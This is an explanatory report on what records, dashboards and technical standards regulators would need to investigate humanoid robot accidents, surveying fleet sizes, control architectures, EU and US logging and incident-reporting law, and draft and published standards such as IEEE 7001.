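# Records, dashboards and standards for regulating fleets of humanoid robots

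## Why regulators need records from humanoid robots

A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, with a torso and two arms on either two legs or a wheeled base. Factories have used robot arms for decades, mostly behind barriers and mostly for movements a programmer specified in advance. Many newer humanoid robots use neural networks to determine their movements, and a growing number work in shops, theme parks and other places where the public can walk up to them. When one hurts somebody, the authorities have to work out what happened from whatever the robot and its maker recorded.

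Accident records can contain very little detail, even for ordinary robot arms. On 5 February 2019, an American worker troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed its interlocked door, and a robotic arm ruptured the worker's intestines. The summary in The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, which is based on a document from the US workplace safety regulator, gives the time, circumstances and injury, but not the arm's make or model, its software version or why it moved.

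### How many there are

The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robot shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year earlier. It counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Another research firm, Omdia, estimated just over 13,000 shipments for all of 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

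Estimates of humanoid robot shipments differ widely, so the size of the fleet is uncertain. TechNode (2026) reported about 19,100 shipments in the first half of 2026, more than 97% of them by Chinese manufacturers. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese vendors alone shipped over 30,000 in the same six months, a figure more than 50% higher. The two counts may use different definitions of a humanoid robot or different rules for when a robot counts as shipped.

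The number of robots in use is even harder to determine. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecasts more than 100,000 cumulative installations by 2027. Adding the 16,000 installations in its title to the 38,000 shipments of 2026 gives about 54,000 robots delivered in under two years, but a delivered robot may be working daily, standing in a laboratory or broken. AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, had by its own count built 20,000 humanoid robots by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That total roughly matches Counterpoint's and Omdia's figures for the company.

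Where humanoid robots are used matters as much as how many there are. According to Counterpoint, entertainment, research and the production of training data together accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Service and guidance roles, such as greeting visitors, accounted for roughly 19%, manufacturing for 13% and warehousing for 5%. Growth in the third quarter came mostly from theme parks, retail and public venues, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. The typical humanoid robot of 2026 is therefore more likely to encounter members of the public than trained factory workers, and workplace safety rules alone will not cover everyone near it.

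### Layers of control

Several pieces of software, and sometimes a person, share control of a humanoid robot. The top layer is a learned control model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Engineers often call it a vision-language-action model. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on such robots, distinguishes a planning module, which breaks an instruction into steps, from a policy module, which picks the next action. A vision-language-action model does both jobs. Another module beneath it converts the chosen action into motions that the joints can perform.

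A conventional controller usually handles balance. It takes the motion requested by the layer above and calculates the force each joint must supply, subject to limits on friction, joint range and balance. Engineers wrote its equations and can inspect them. *Part III* of an unsigned survey of the field lists Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics among the firms that keep such a controller.

By contrast, *Introducing Helix 02*, from the American firm Figure, describes three learned layers. A slow model interprets the scene and the instruction. A faster one sets targets for every joint 200 times a second, and a third, with ten million parameters, handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Figure says the third model replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

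Separate safety functions can override the rest of the robot's controls. Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, stops or sits down if it detects a person too close, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Sitting is an option because a two-legged robot has to keep balancing, and cutting its power, as is usual with a robot arm, may make it fall on someone nearby. Learned and conventional parts are not fully separate here either, since Digit 5 uses AI algorithms to recognise that a person is near.

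Finally, a remote operator may step in to steer the robot, or may watch it from elsewhere. Outsiders often cannot tell when an operator has stepped in. In October 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Unitree released a video of its H2-X robot fighting off an intruder and lifting a car. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of robotics news, noted that the footage did not show whether an operator was steering. Figure states that nobody steered the robots in its videos. Viewers cannot check that claim, but a record of each handover between person and machine would show whether it was true.

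### Why the code does not give the reason

Investigators can search hand-written control software for the condition that made a robot take a step. They cannot do this with Figure's balance network, because its behaviour comes from ten million numbers that training adjusted together, using more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and many simulated trials. No line in it corresponds to a rule such as "stop if a person is within a metre". The larger models above it present the same difficulty. A regulator therefore cannot work out from the models alone why the robot moved its leg at a particular moment.

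A regulator can reconstruct the situation if the robot recorded the images it received, the instruction in force, the exact version of the model and the movement it produced. An engineer can then feed the same inputs to the same model and see whether the same movement results. The engineer can also change one thing, such as removing a bystander from the image, and run the model again. These tests don't fully explain the movement, but they provide much more evidence about its causes than the model's weights alone. They can't be done if any of the inputs is missing, or if the manufacturer has replaced the model without keeping a copy.

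Manufacturers routinely replace robots' software over the internet, and one release can alter every robot in a fleet, meaning a group that one operator runs or that one manufacturer supplies and updates together. In November 2026 the Chinese firm Noetix released version 3.2.0 of the software for its Bumi robot. Gasgoo's *Noetix Robotics Rolls Out OTA V3.2.0 Update for Bumi Robot* (2026) lists among the changes a storage sequence that starts automatically when the battery falls below 5%, and a cloud service through which a user can control several robots at once. The first change makes the robot move without a command from anyone nearby, and the second means that one mistaken command could move several robots.

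A worn bearing tends to fail in one robot at a time, which gives inspectors some warning. A software fault can reach the whole fleet overnight, and the next update may remove it just as fast, leaving no chance to study it. American consumer safety rules are poorly suited to products that change this way. Ingold (2026) points out in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* that these rules assume products stay substantially the same after they leave the factory.

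### Four questions and four tools

In *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy*, Herda (2026) reported that a humanoid robot had kicked a small child in the stomach at a public display, and that people were now arguing about who was to blame. Several layers of control could have caused the kick. The robot may have been replaying a fixed routine when the child walked into its path; Figure says that most humanoid systems replay motions from an offline plan with little feedback. A remote operator may have sent the command. The balance controller may have moved a leg to prevent a fall, or a learned model may have misread the scene. A different person or firm could be responsible in each case, and the cases could all look the same on video.

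To sort them out, and to judge whether the kick was a freak event, a regulator has to answer four questions.

| Question | Tool | What it would hold in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Which robot was it? | Identity code | A unique number that leads to the manufacturer, the model and the operator responsible that day |
| What did it do? | Log | Joint movements, contacts, falls and stops in the seconds around the kick, each with its time |
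| What led it to do so? | Decision record | Software version, camera images, instruction, the movement selected, any remote command and any response from the safety function |
| How often does this happen across the fleet? | Dashboard | Comparable contacts among all robots on the same software, set against the hours they spent near people |

China already runs a register that gives humanoid robots identity codes. A log is a time-stamped record of events that a machine writes automatically, and its designers have to decide how much detail to keep. In Figure's best-known demonstration, a robot does a four-minute dishwasher task that the company counts as 61 actions. At the rates Figure gives, the middle layer of the robot's control system would have issued about 48,000 sets of joint targets in that time, and the bottom layer about 240,000 sets of commands. A log of the 61 actions would be easy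 to read, but if a robot injured someone, it might well omit the half-second when the injury happened.

Logs amount to an audit trail only if they are complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct what happened, in what order and on whose authority. They also have to survive an accident and remain unaltered afterwards. A robot therefore needs a data recorder, the device or software that keeps its log safe for investigators. One proposal is called the "ethical black box". The storage should be tamper-evident, so that altering or deleting an entry leaves a detectable trace.

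### Who would read the data

A safety regulator watches many firms at once and mainly needs rates and trends, with enough detail to decide whether to halt an update or recall a model. An independent auditor checks whether a firm's reports are true, so needs to sample the original logs and confirm that nothing is missing. An accident investigator needs the most detailed record available of a minute or two of one robot's operation. In court, the parties are likely to dispute who was responsible, including who gave the instruction, who approved the software and who knew of earlier incidents, and whether the record has stayed intact since the accident.

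Ingold notes that in the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Federal Trade Commission each have part of the jurisdiction, and that current law leaves it unclear which agency should receive reports of robot incidents. Liability is also unclear. After an injury at home, Ingold's possible defendants include the hardware manufacturer, the developer of the model, the firm that combined the two and the owner who gave a vague command. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) describes a similar problem in workplaces, where several organisations share a robot's data and handle it differently, and legal accountability may be unclear after an accident or a near miss.

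Their paper also gives the best reason for restraint, which is that the cameras and microphones that would explain an accident also record everyone in the room. How sensitive a recording is depends on where the robot was and who was nearby. A regulator who wants to know how often a model of robot falls over doesn't need video from people's kitchens, but an investigator may need a few seconds of video from one kitchen. It therefore seems sensible to give each reader access to a different part of the record, though such a system is harder to build than a single archive.

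### An operator's screen and a regulator's dashboard

Firms already monitor their robots on screens, using fleet-management software that turns telemetry, the data robots send to a server while they work, into battery levels, locations and jobs completed. The figures firms publish from these systems reflect what they care about. Boston Dynamics announced in December 2026 that its Stretch warehouse robots, which are not humanoid, had unloaded 50 million boxes and were handling about 800,000 cases a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Such figures are useful to a customer deciding whether to buy, but a regulator can learn almost nothing from them about danger to people.

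A dashboard for regulators would summarise data from many robots, ideally from competing firms using the same definitions, and let the viewer open the record behind any figure. Most importantly, it would need data on exposure, meaning how much the robots were used, so that incident counts can be converted into rates. Ten collisions would be alarming in 1,000 robot-hours near people but might not be in a million.

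Which hours are counted also matters. By September 2026, Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, nine of which were then active. Digit models before the Digit 5 had to work behind physical barriers, so nearly all of those hours must have passed with no person within reach. The total is therefore a poor measure of exposure, and a clean record over those hours would be weak evidence of how the Digit 5 behaves beside a person.

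### Laws and standards

Whether this data exists depends on what manufacturers and operators (called providers and deployers in EU law on AI) have to record. Authorities can penalise a firm that breaks a law. A voluntary standard is a published technical specification that a firm may ignore unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a manufacturer follows it, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A type C standard sets safety requirements for one kind of machine rather than for machines in general. It can also be a harmonised standard, but even then a manufacturer may choose another way to show that it complies with the law.

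Standards take years to write, and humanoid robots have changed faster. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that the adaptation of key safety standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Far fewer dealt with cybersecurity or standards.

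## What European and American law requires robots to record

As of early December 2026, neither the European Union nor the US federal government requires a humanoid robot to log its own movements. A new EU machinery regulation will require some records from 20 January 2027, but these will cover only part of what an accident investigator needs. American law mostly requires firms to report injuries and hazards after the event, and lets them decide what the robot records.

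### Logs under the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets the safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone may sell it or put it to use in the EU. It defines machinery as linked parts with a drive system and at least one part that moves, which includes humanoid robots. Annex III lists the requirements, and its section 1.2.1, on control systems, contains two separate recording duties.

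The broader duty is to record changes to the machine. The control system must keep a "tracing log" of interventions and of every version of safety software uploaded after the sale, and the log must remain available for five years after the upload. If a manufacturer sends a robot new safety software on 1 March 2027, the entry must remain available until 1 March 2032. An investigator in 2030 could therefore still establish which version was running when the robot hurt someone. The Regulation doesn't define "intervention" or specify when the five years begin if there was no upload, for example when a technician changed a speed limit by hand.

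Section 1.1.9 supports this log by requiring a machine to collect evidence of any intervention in its software or change to its configuration, whether legitimate or not. The machine must also be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. A firm would find it hard to deny an overnight update to a robot that meets these requirements.

The other duty in section 1.2.1 comes closer to requiring a record of why a robot acted. It applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. These machines must record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems and retain it for one year after collection. For a robot that stops when its cameras detect a person, the data would presumably include the detection, the stop command and the time of each. The Regulation doesn't specify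 the data fields, the sampling rate or whether the camera images must be kept.

These records would have been of limited use in investigating the robot that kicked a child at a public display. If a software-based safety system failed to detect the child, its data should show that. But the learned control model that may have chosen the movement does not count as a safety system just because it moves the leg. The manufacturer therefore does not have to record the instruction the model received, the images it used or the movement it selected.

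The Regulation also doesn't define "self-evolving" behaviour, so it is unclear which robots have it. A neural network that keeps learning in a customer's building would surely qualify. But many robots run a network whose parameters stay fixed until the manufacturer sends an update, and their makers could argue that nothing in the machine evolves by itself. Regulators could answer that such a network acquired its behaviour through training, and that the Regulation refers elsewhere to "machine learning approaches". If the manufacturers' reading prevails, the one-year duty will not apply to much of the current fleet.

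### Who may ask for the records

Both duties exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity of the machinery" with Annex III. Only a competent national authority may ask for the data, and it must do so by a reasoned request. The wording gives injured people, insurers and independent auditors no access. The logs are also a poor basis for statistics, because an authority would have to justify each request as a check on compliance.

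Article 10 of the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep a technical file for at least ten years after a machine goes on sale. Authorities can demand any source code or programming logic in the file if they need it to check compliance. However, Article 3 defines source code as software written in a programming language that humans can understand, which hardly describes the millions of numbers in a neural network. "Programming logic" may be broad enough to include them, but the text is unclear.

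Article 10 also requires a manufacturer to inform authorities immediately if it has reason to believe that a machine breaks the rules and presents a risk. An accident doesn't trigger this duty if the manufacturer believes the robot complies. Since December 2024, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation has also required manufacturers of consumer products to notify authorities of accidents that kill or seriously harm someone.

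From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will also require products with digital elements to record relevant internal activity, such as access to data or changes to functions, unless the user opts out. These records could show that an intruder had taken over a robot, but the Act sets no period for keeping them.

### The supervisory function

The Machinery Regulation does require a live flow of information for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines that can carry out all their essential safety functions in their working area without an operator constantly involved. Under section 3.2.4 of Annex III, such a machine must, where relevant, have a "supervisory function" that lets a person elsewhere receive information and alerts and give limited orders. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive.

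The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alerts about present or imminent dangerous situations. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These orders must work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.

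A remote operator who steers a humanoid robot's arms does more than this function allows. The Regulation's definition of a driver includes someone who guides a machine by remote control, and separate rules require a remotely controlled machine to stop automatically if, for instance, the driver loses control. None of these provisions requires a record of when control passed between the robot and a person, or of what the supervisor saw. The operator's staff can therefore use the required screen while they work, but its contents need not be saved when they change.

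### Robots outside the Regulation

The Regulation excludes several kinds of machines used in the places where humanoid robots are most common. It doesn't apply to specific equipment for fairgrounds and amusement parks, machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, or machines intended to move performers during artistic performances. A robot built as a theme park attraction may therefore be excluded, but a general-purpose robot that greets visitors there is probably covered, because it wasn't designed specifically for that setting.

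Household robots are harder to classify. The Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use, insofar as they fall under the European Union's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. A humanoid robot that loads dishwashers and connects to the internet could arguably count as such an appliance. None of the logging requirements described above would then apply to its manufacturer.

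At trade fairs, exhibitions, demonstrations and similar events, an exhibitor may also show a machine that doesn't comply, so a robot on display may have no log. A visible sign must say that the machine doesn't comply, and there must be adequate measures to protect people during demonstrations.

Machines lawfully placed on the market before 20 January 2027 can stay on it. Later updates will rarely bring them under the new requirements, because the Regulation's definition of a "substantial modification" excludes any change the manufacturer foresaw or planned. Most humanoid robots delivered in Europe so far will therefore never have to keep these records.

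### When a humanoid robot counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets more detailed duties on logs and incidents, but they apply mainly to "high-risk" AI systems. A humanoid robot can contain such a system because of its safety equipment or because of what people use it for.

Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of safety systems with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. The AI that Agility's Digit 5 uses to recognise a nearby person would be high-risk if it triggers the protective stop and counts as self-evolving.

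The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The preamble adds that systems meant solely for automation, convenience or better performance have no safety function.

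Figure's learned balance network, for example, probably meets the definition, because a falling robot can injure someone. But it is high-risk only if the Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment, which depends on whether balancing is a safety function or simply part of how the robot stands up. A robot with learned movements and a conventional emergency stop might not be high-risk, while one with a learned person detector would be. There is some logic in scrutinising the last safeguard most closely, but an investigator may find that the law required no logs from the model that chose a harmful movement.

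The other way a robot's software can count as high-risk, through its use, is simpler. Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses, including recognising emotions and evaluating workers' performance. These would cover software that infers customers' moods in a reception robot or rates nearby workers in a warehouse robot. The logging duty would apply to that software, but not necessarily to the software that controls the robot's movement.

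### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

Article 12 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support monitoring after sale, and allow the deployer to monitor the system's operation. The Article sets minimum contents for the logs only for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data. A robot manufacturer would otherwise have to decide which events to record, perhaps with help from a technical standard.

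Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 imposes the same minimum on the deployer for logs under the deployer's control. The deployer must also monitor the system and, if it seems to present a risk, suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. A robot's recordings may be stored on the machine in a customer's warehouse, on the manufacturer's server, or on both, so the duty to keep them may fall on the deployer, the provider, or both.

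Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its systems perform throughout their lifetime. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a firm to monitor its whole fleet. The provider needs a written plan, but the Act doesn't prescribe common measures such as falls per thousand hours, so figures from two diligent manufacturers may not be comparable. The 2026 amendments dropped a compulsory template for the plan, and the European Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027.

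Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, as soon as it establishes a causal link with the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must also investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. For robots that receive software over the internet, this rule could preserve evidence that an update would otherwise destroy.

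The threshold for reporting is high. A serious incident involves death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. A kick that leaves a bruise would probably not qualify, nor would a robot falling beside someone without touching them. Authorities would learn about the worst events, but not about the near misses that might have warned of them or the hours of use needed to calculate an incident rate.

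Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to a provider's documentation and to its training and testing data, through remote technical tools where appropriate. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have not been enough. Article 21 gives them access to the logs on a reasoned request. An authority may therefore look into a provider's systems remotely for a particular inquiry, but the Act does not provide for a permanent connection.

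### How the 2026 amendments changed the position of machinery

The original AI Act would have applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the sensitive uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its preamble attributes the change to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

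More important for robots, the amendments moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to high-risk systems in Section B products. These include the classification rule in Article 6(1) and a new article on testing in real-world conditions, but not the duties on logs, monitoring and incidents.

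Instead, the Commission must write equivalent duties into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The acts must reflect the AI Act's core requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 12, and also its Articles 17 (on quality management), 19, 72 and 73. They must apply by 2 August 2028. The change was contentious, and KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, notes that the amendment was presented at short notice. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from a French occupational-risk body, describes the aim as reorganising the obligations rather than removing them, but finds that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

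The Commission's instructions omit Articles 26 and 74. Omitting Article 74 may not matter much, because the Machinery Regulation has its own powers of access. Omitting Article 26 is more serious, because it requires deployers to keep logs, suspend a dangerous system and report incidents. The Machinery Regulation is addressed to manufacturers, importers and distributors, and largely leaves it to member states to protect people while a machine is in use. If a robot's log is stored only on the customer's premises, EU law may not require the customer to keep it.

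The AI Act also has a grace period for existing models. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This matters for the sensitive uses in Annex III. Whether machinery gets a similar exemption will depend on the delegated acts.

### Liability when evidence is missing

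Safety law penalises a firm that fails to keep a required record. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, could make a missing record expensive in court as well. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries that defective products cause, without proof of negligence, and treats software as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

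The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. If a learned model controls the robot, this could be nearly impossible for someone outside the company. Article 9 therefore lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

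Under Article 10, a court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. The Directive's preamble applies the safety-rule presumption to a product that lacks the legally required means of logging its operation. A court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions, but it may have little evidence for doing so without a log.

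*Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026), which specifies a monitoring device for robots, says that EU law attaches "a defined legal consequence" to missing evidence of how a machine behaved. That is true when the law required the firm to record the evidence or the firm withheld it. It is less clear when the firm never recorded the data or lawfully deleted it, because defendants must disclose only evidence at their disposal. A cautious lawyer might advise a manufacturer to record less, in case the data proves a defect.

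The Machinery Regulation requires data on safety decisions to be kept for only one year, but an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. If the claimant waits 18 months, the best evidence may already have been lawfully deleted. A manufacturer could also object that the regulation requires the data "exclusively" for checks by authorities, and courts will have to decide whether that wording keeps it out of a civil case.

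### Access through the Data Act

The EU's Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, gives rights over a connected product's data to its user, meaning whoever owns the product or has a contractual right to use it. *China's data regulator plans standards for embodied AI* (Stan, 2026) describes Europe as regulating who may access the data a machine generates. Since 12 September 2025, a manufacturer that holds readily available data from a robot has had to give it to the user on request and, where relevant and technically feasible, continuously and in real time. The user can have the data sent to someone else, such as a repair firm or an independent auditor. Connected products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must also be designed to make such data accessible.

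A warehouse company could use these rights to build its own record of joint readings, faults and stops, and compare it with what the manufacturer reports. But the Data Act doesn't require a robot to generate or keep any particular data. It also generally excludes information that a firm derives from the raw readings through its own complex analysis, which may include a learned model's internal workings. A bystander injured by the robot gets no access because they are not a user. Public bodies can demand data from companies only in cases of exceptional need, such as a public emergency.

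### Injury and hazard reports in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires most American employers with more than ten workers to record work-related injuries, whatever the cause, and keep the records for five years. Every employer under OSHA's jurisdiction must report a death within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. The standard form has fields for what the worker was doing, what happened and what object caused the harm, but not for a robot's software version or sensor data. Because the rules protect employees, they do not cover a customer injured in a shop.

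Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers of consumer products must promptly tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or about an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. This duty would apply to a dangerous home robot, but it depends on what the firm learns about its product, and a firm that keeps few records may not learn of a problem. As of March 2026, the Commission had no mandatory standard for AI-enabled consumer robots, according to Ingold.

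State laws mainly regulate the collection and use of data. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects biometric identifiers, and Ingold puts the damages at $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. California has extensive privacy rules on visual, audio and biometric data. These laws give firms a reason to record less, or at least to delete recordings sooner. Ingold also lists newer AI laws in Colorado, California and Texas. Colorado's was written for decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, and California's for developers of the largest AI models, so neither is well suited to regulating a robot's movements.

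American courts penalise the destruction of evidence. Once a firm can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant data, and a federal court may tell a jury to assume that deliberately destroyed electronic records were unfavourable. As in Europe, this protects existing records but does not oblige the firm to create them.

### The restriction on foreign-made robots

The broadest American measure on humanoid robots so far concerns national security. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which authorises devices that emit radio signals, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment it considers an unacceptable security risk. The public notice from the FCC (2026) quotes a finding by national security agencies that such robots collect data hostile actors could use to watch Americans, and that these actors could "remotely commandeer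 the robots".

Equipment on the list cannot receive a new FCC authorisation, which a company generally needs to import or sell it. The restriction depends on where the robot is produced, not on its maker's nationality. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots* (2026), it covers connected ground robots above 1.9 kg that have environmental sensors, navigation and perception software, and a data connection of at least 200 kilobits per second. For a robot to count as American-made, domestic components must make up 65% of its component costs. The Department of War can exempt a device or a class of devices.

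Under the restriction, companies can still import and sell robot models authorised earlier, owners can keep using their robots, and purchases and use by the federal government are unaffected, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). Any new model or variant needs a new authorisation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). Models already authorised may receive software updates that mitigate harm to consumers until at least 1 January 2029, according to an FCC notice quoted in Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. In October the FCC granted Intel a waiver for foreign-made factory robots, as reported in TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

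The restriction may reduce the number of foreign robots entering the country, but it won't help safety regulators find out what those robots did. It doesn't require any robot, American or foreign, to keep a log, and it creates no system for reporting accidents. An American-made robot can still send all its camera footage to a server, and a foreign model authorised before July 2026 can stay on sale even if it keeps no record of its decisions.

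### Live data and dashboards

Under these European and American laws, authorities generally receive a report after something has gone wrong or ask for a particular record. None of the laws requires a manufacturer or operator to send live data to a regulator, or requires a dashboard for regulators. Where EU law provides for live information, it goes to the supervisor of an autonomous machine or, under the Data Act, to the user.

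The closest thing to an official view across fleets is the data on accidents and other harm that member states must send the Commission under Article 6 of the Machinery Regulation. They must do this every five years, beginning in July 2025, to help the Commission decide which categories of machine need stricter assessment. Humanoid robots are not one of those categories. A model of robot could be launched, updated dozens of times and withdrawn between two reports.

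| Duty | What is recorded or reported | How long it is kept | Who sees it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation: tracing log | Interventions and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after upload | National authority, on reasoned request | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation: decision data | Safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems in "self-evolving" machines | One year after collection | National authority, on reasoned request | 20 January 2027 |
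| Machinery Regulation: supervisory function | Live status and alerts; no duty to record them | No period set | The machine's supervisor | 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: security log | Relevant internal activity, unless the user opts out | No period set | Mainly the user | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: logs for sensitive uses | Events relevant to risk, modification and monitoring | At least six months | Provider and deployer; authority on reasoned request | 2 December 2027 |
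| AI Act: serious incidents in sensitive uses | Deaths, serious harm and other listed events, within 2, 10 or 15 days | No period set | Market surveillance authority | 2 December 2027 in practice |
| Delegated acts for high-risk AI in machinery | Logs, monitoring and incidents, modelled on the AI Act | To be set | To be set | By 2 August 2028 |
| Product Liability Directive: disclosure | Relevant evidence that the defendant holds | No period set | Claimant, through a court | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
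| Data Act: access | Readily available data from the robot | No period set | User, and anyone the user chooses | 12 September 2025 |
| OSHA: injury records | Work-related injuries and their circumstances | Five years | OSHA and employees | In force |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission: hazard reports | Hazardous defects and serious risks | No period for robot data | The Commission | In force |
| FCC restriction | No robot data | Not applicable | Not applicable | 28 July 2026 |

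## Which technical standards exist and what they leave out

EU law will soon require some robots to keep logs, but leaves most of the logs' contents to technical standards. As of early December 2026, no published international standard appears to specify what a humanoid robot should record or what a regulator should be able to see. Several general standards cover part of this, and the closest ones are still drafts.

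IEEE 7001-2021, from the professional body for engineers, is the published standard most relevant to oversight. It grades how transparent an autonomous system is. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published safety standards for industrial robots (ISO 10218, revised in 2025) and personal care robots (ISO 13482, from 2014). *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), which ISO wrote with the International Electrotechnical Commission, classifies the information that different people may need about an AI system. It gives them a common vocabulary, but it isn't a specification for a log.

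The main drafts are ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems; prEN 18229-1, its European companion; and ISO 25785-1, on the safety of industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) describes a trade magazine's guide to five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots. None of the five had been published when the guide was written, and a new edition of ISO 13482 was in final approval.

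Nobody has yet agreed on a common format for recording the decisions of a learned control model, or on common measures of falls, contacts and hours spent near people. Work on incident reports has barely begun. *Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, from the British standards body BSI, presents a proposal for ISO/IEC 25870, which would define the data elements of such reports. This could make accident reports from different manufacturers comparable, but a regulator would still need exposure data to calculate accident rates.

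### Grading transparency with IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 treats transparency as measurable. It recognises five groups with different needs: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale, from level 0 (no transparency) to level 5. A manufacturer can use the scales to specify a new robot, and an assessor can use them to grade an existing one.

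Alan Winfield and other members of the working group explained the scales in a 2021 paper on the draft. For users, level 1 requires documentation with examples of how the system will behave, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, users can ask the machine why it just did something, and at level 4 they can also ask what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 requires continuous explanations adapted to the user.

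The certifiers' scale covers evidence about how the system was designed and tested, while the investigators' scale covers recordings of the system's actions and, at higher levels, its decisions and the reasons for them. Separate scales are useful because an explanation that satisfies a user may be poor evidence. A robot with a language model could easily answer "I moved my leg to keep my balance", but that answer may have little connection with the computation that moved the leg, so an investigator would need the original data to check it.

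The working group's paper illustrates the method with fictional machines, including a robot toy. The method can also be applied to an imaginary humanoid robot that greets customers in a shop. If the robot came with a manual and interactive training but couldn't explain its actions and saved nothing after an accident, it would reach level 2 for users and level 0 for investigators. If the manufacturer added a function that answers "why did you do that?", the robot could reach level 3 for users while remaining at level 0 for investigators.

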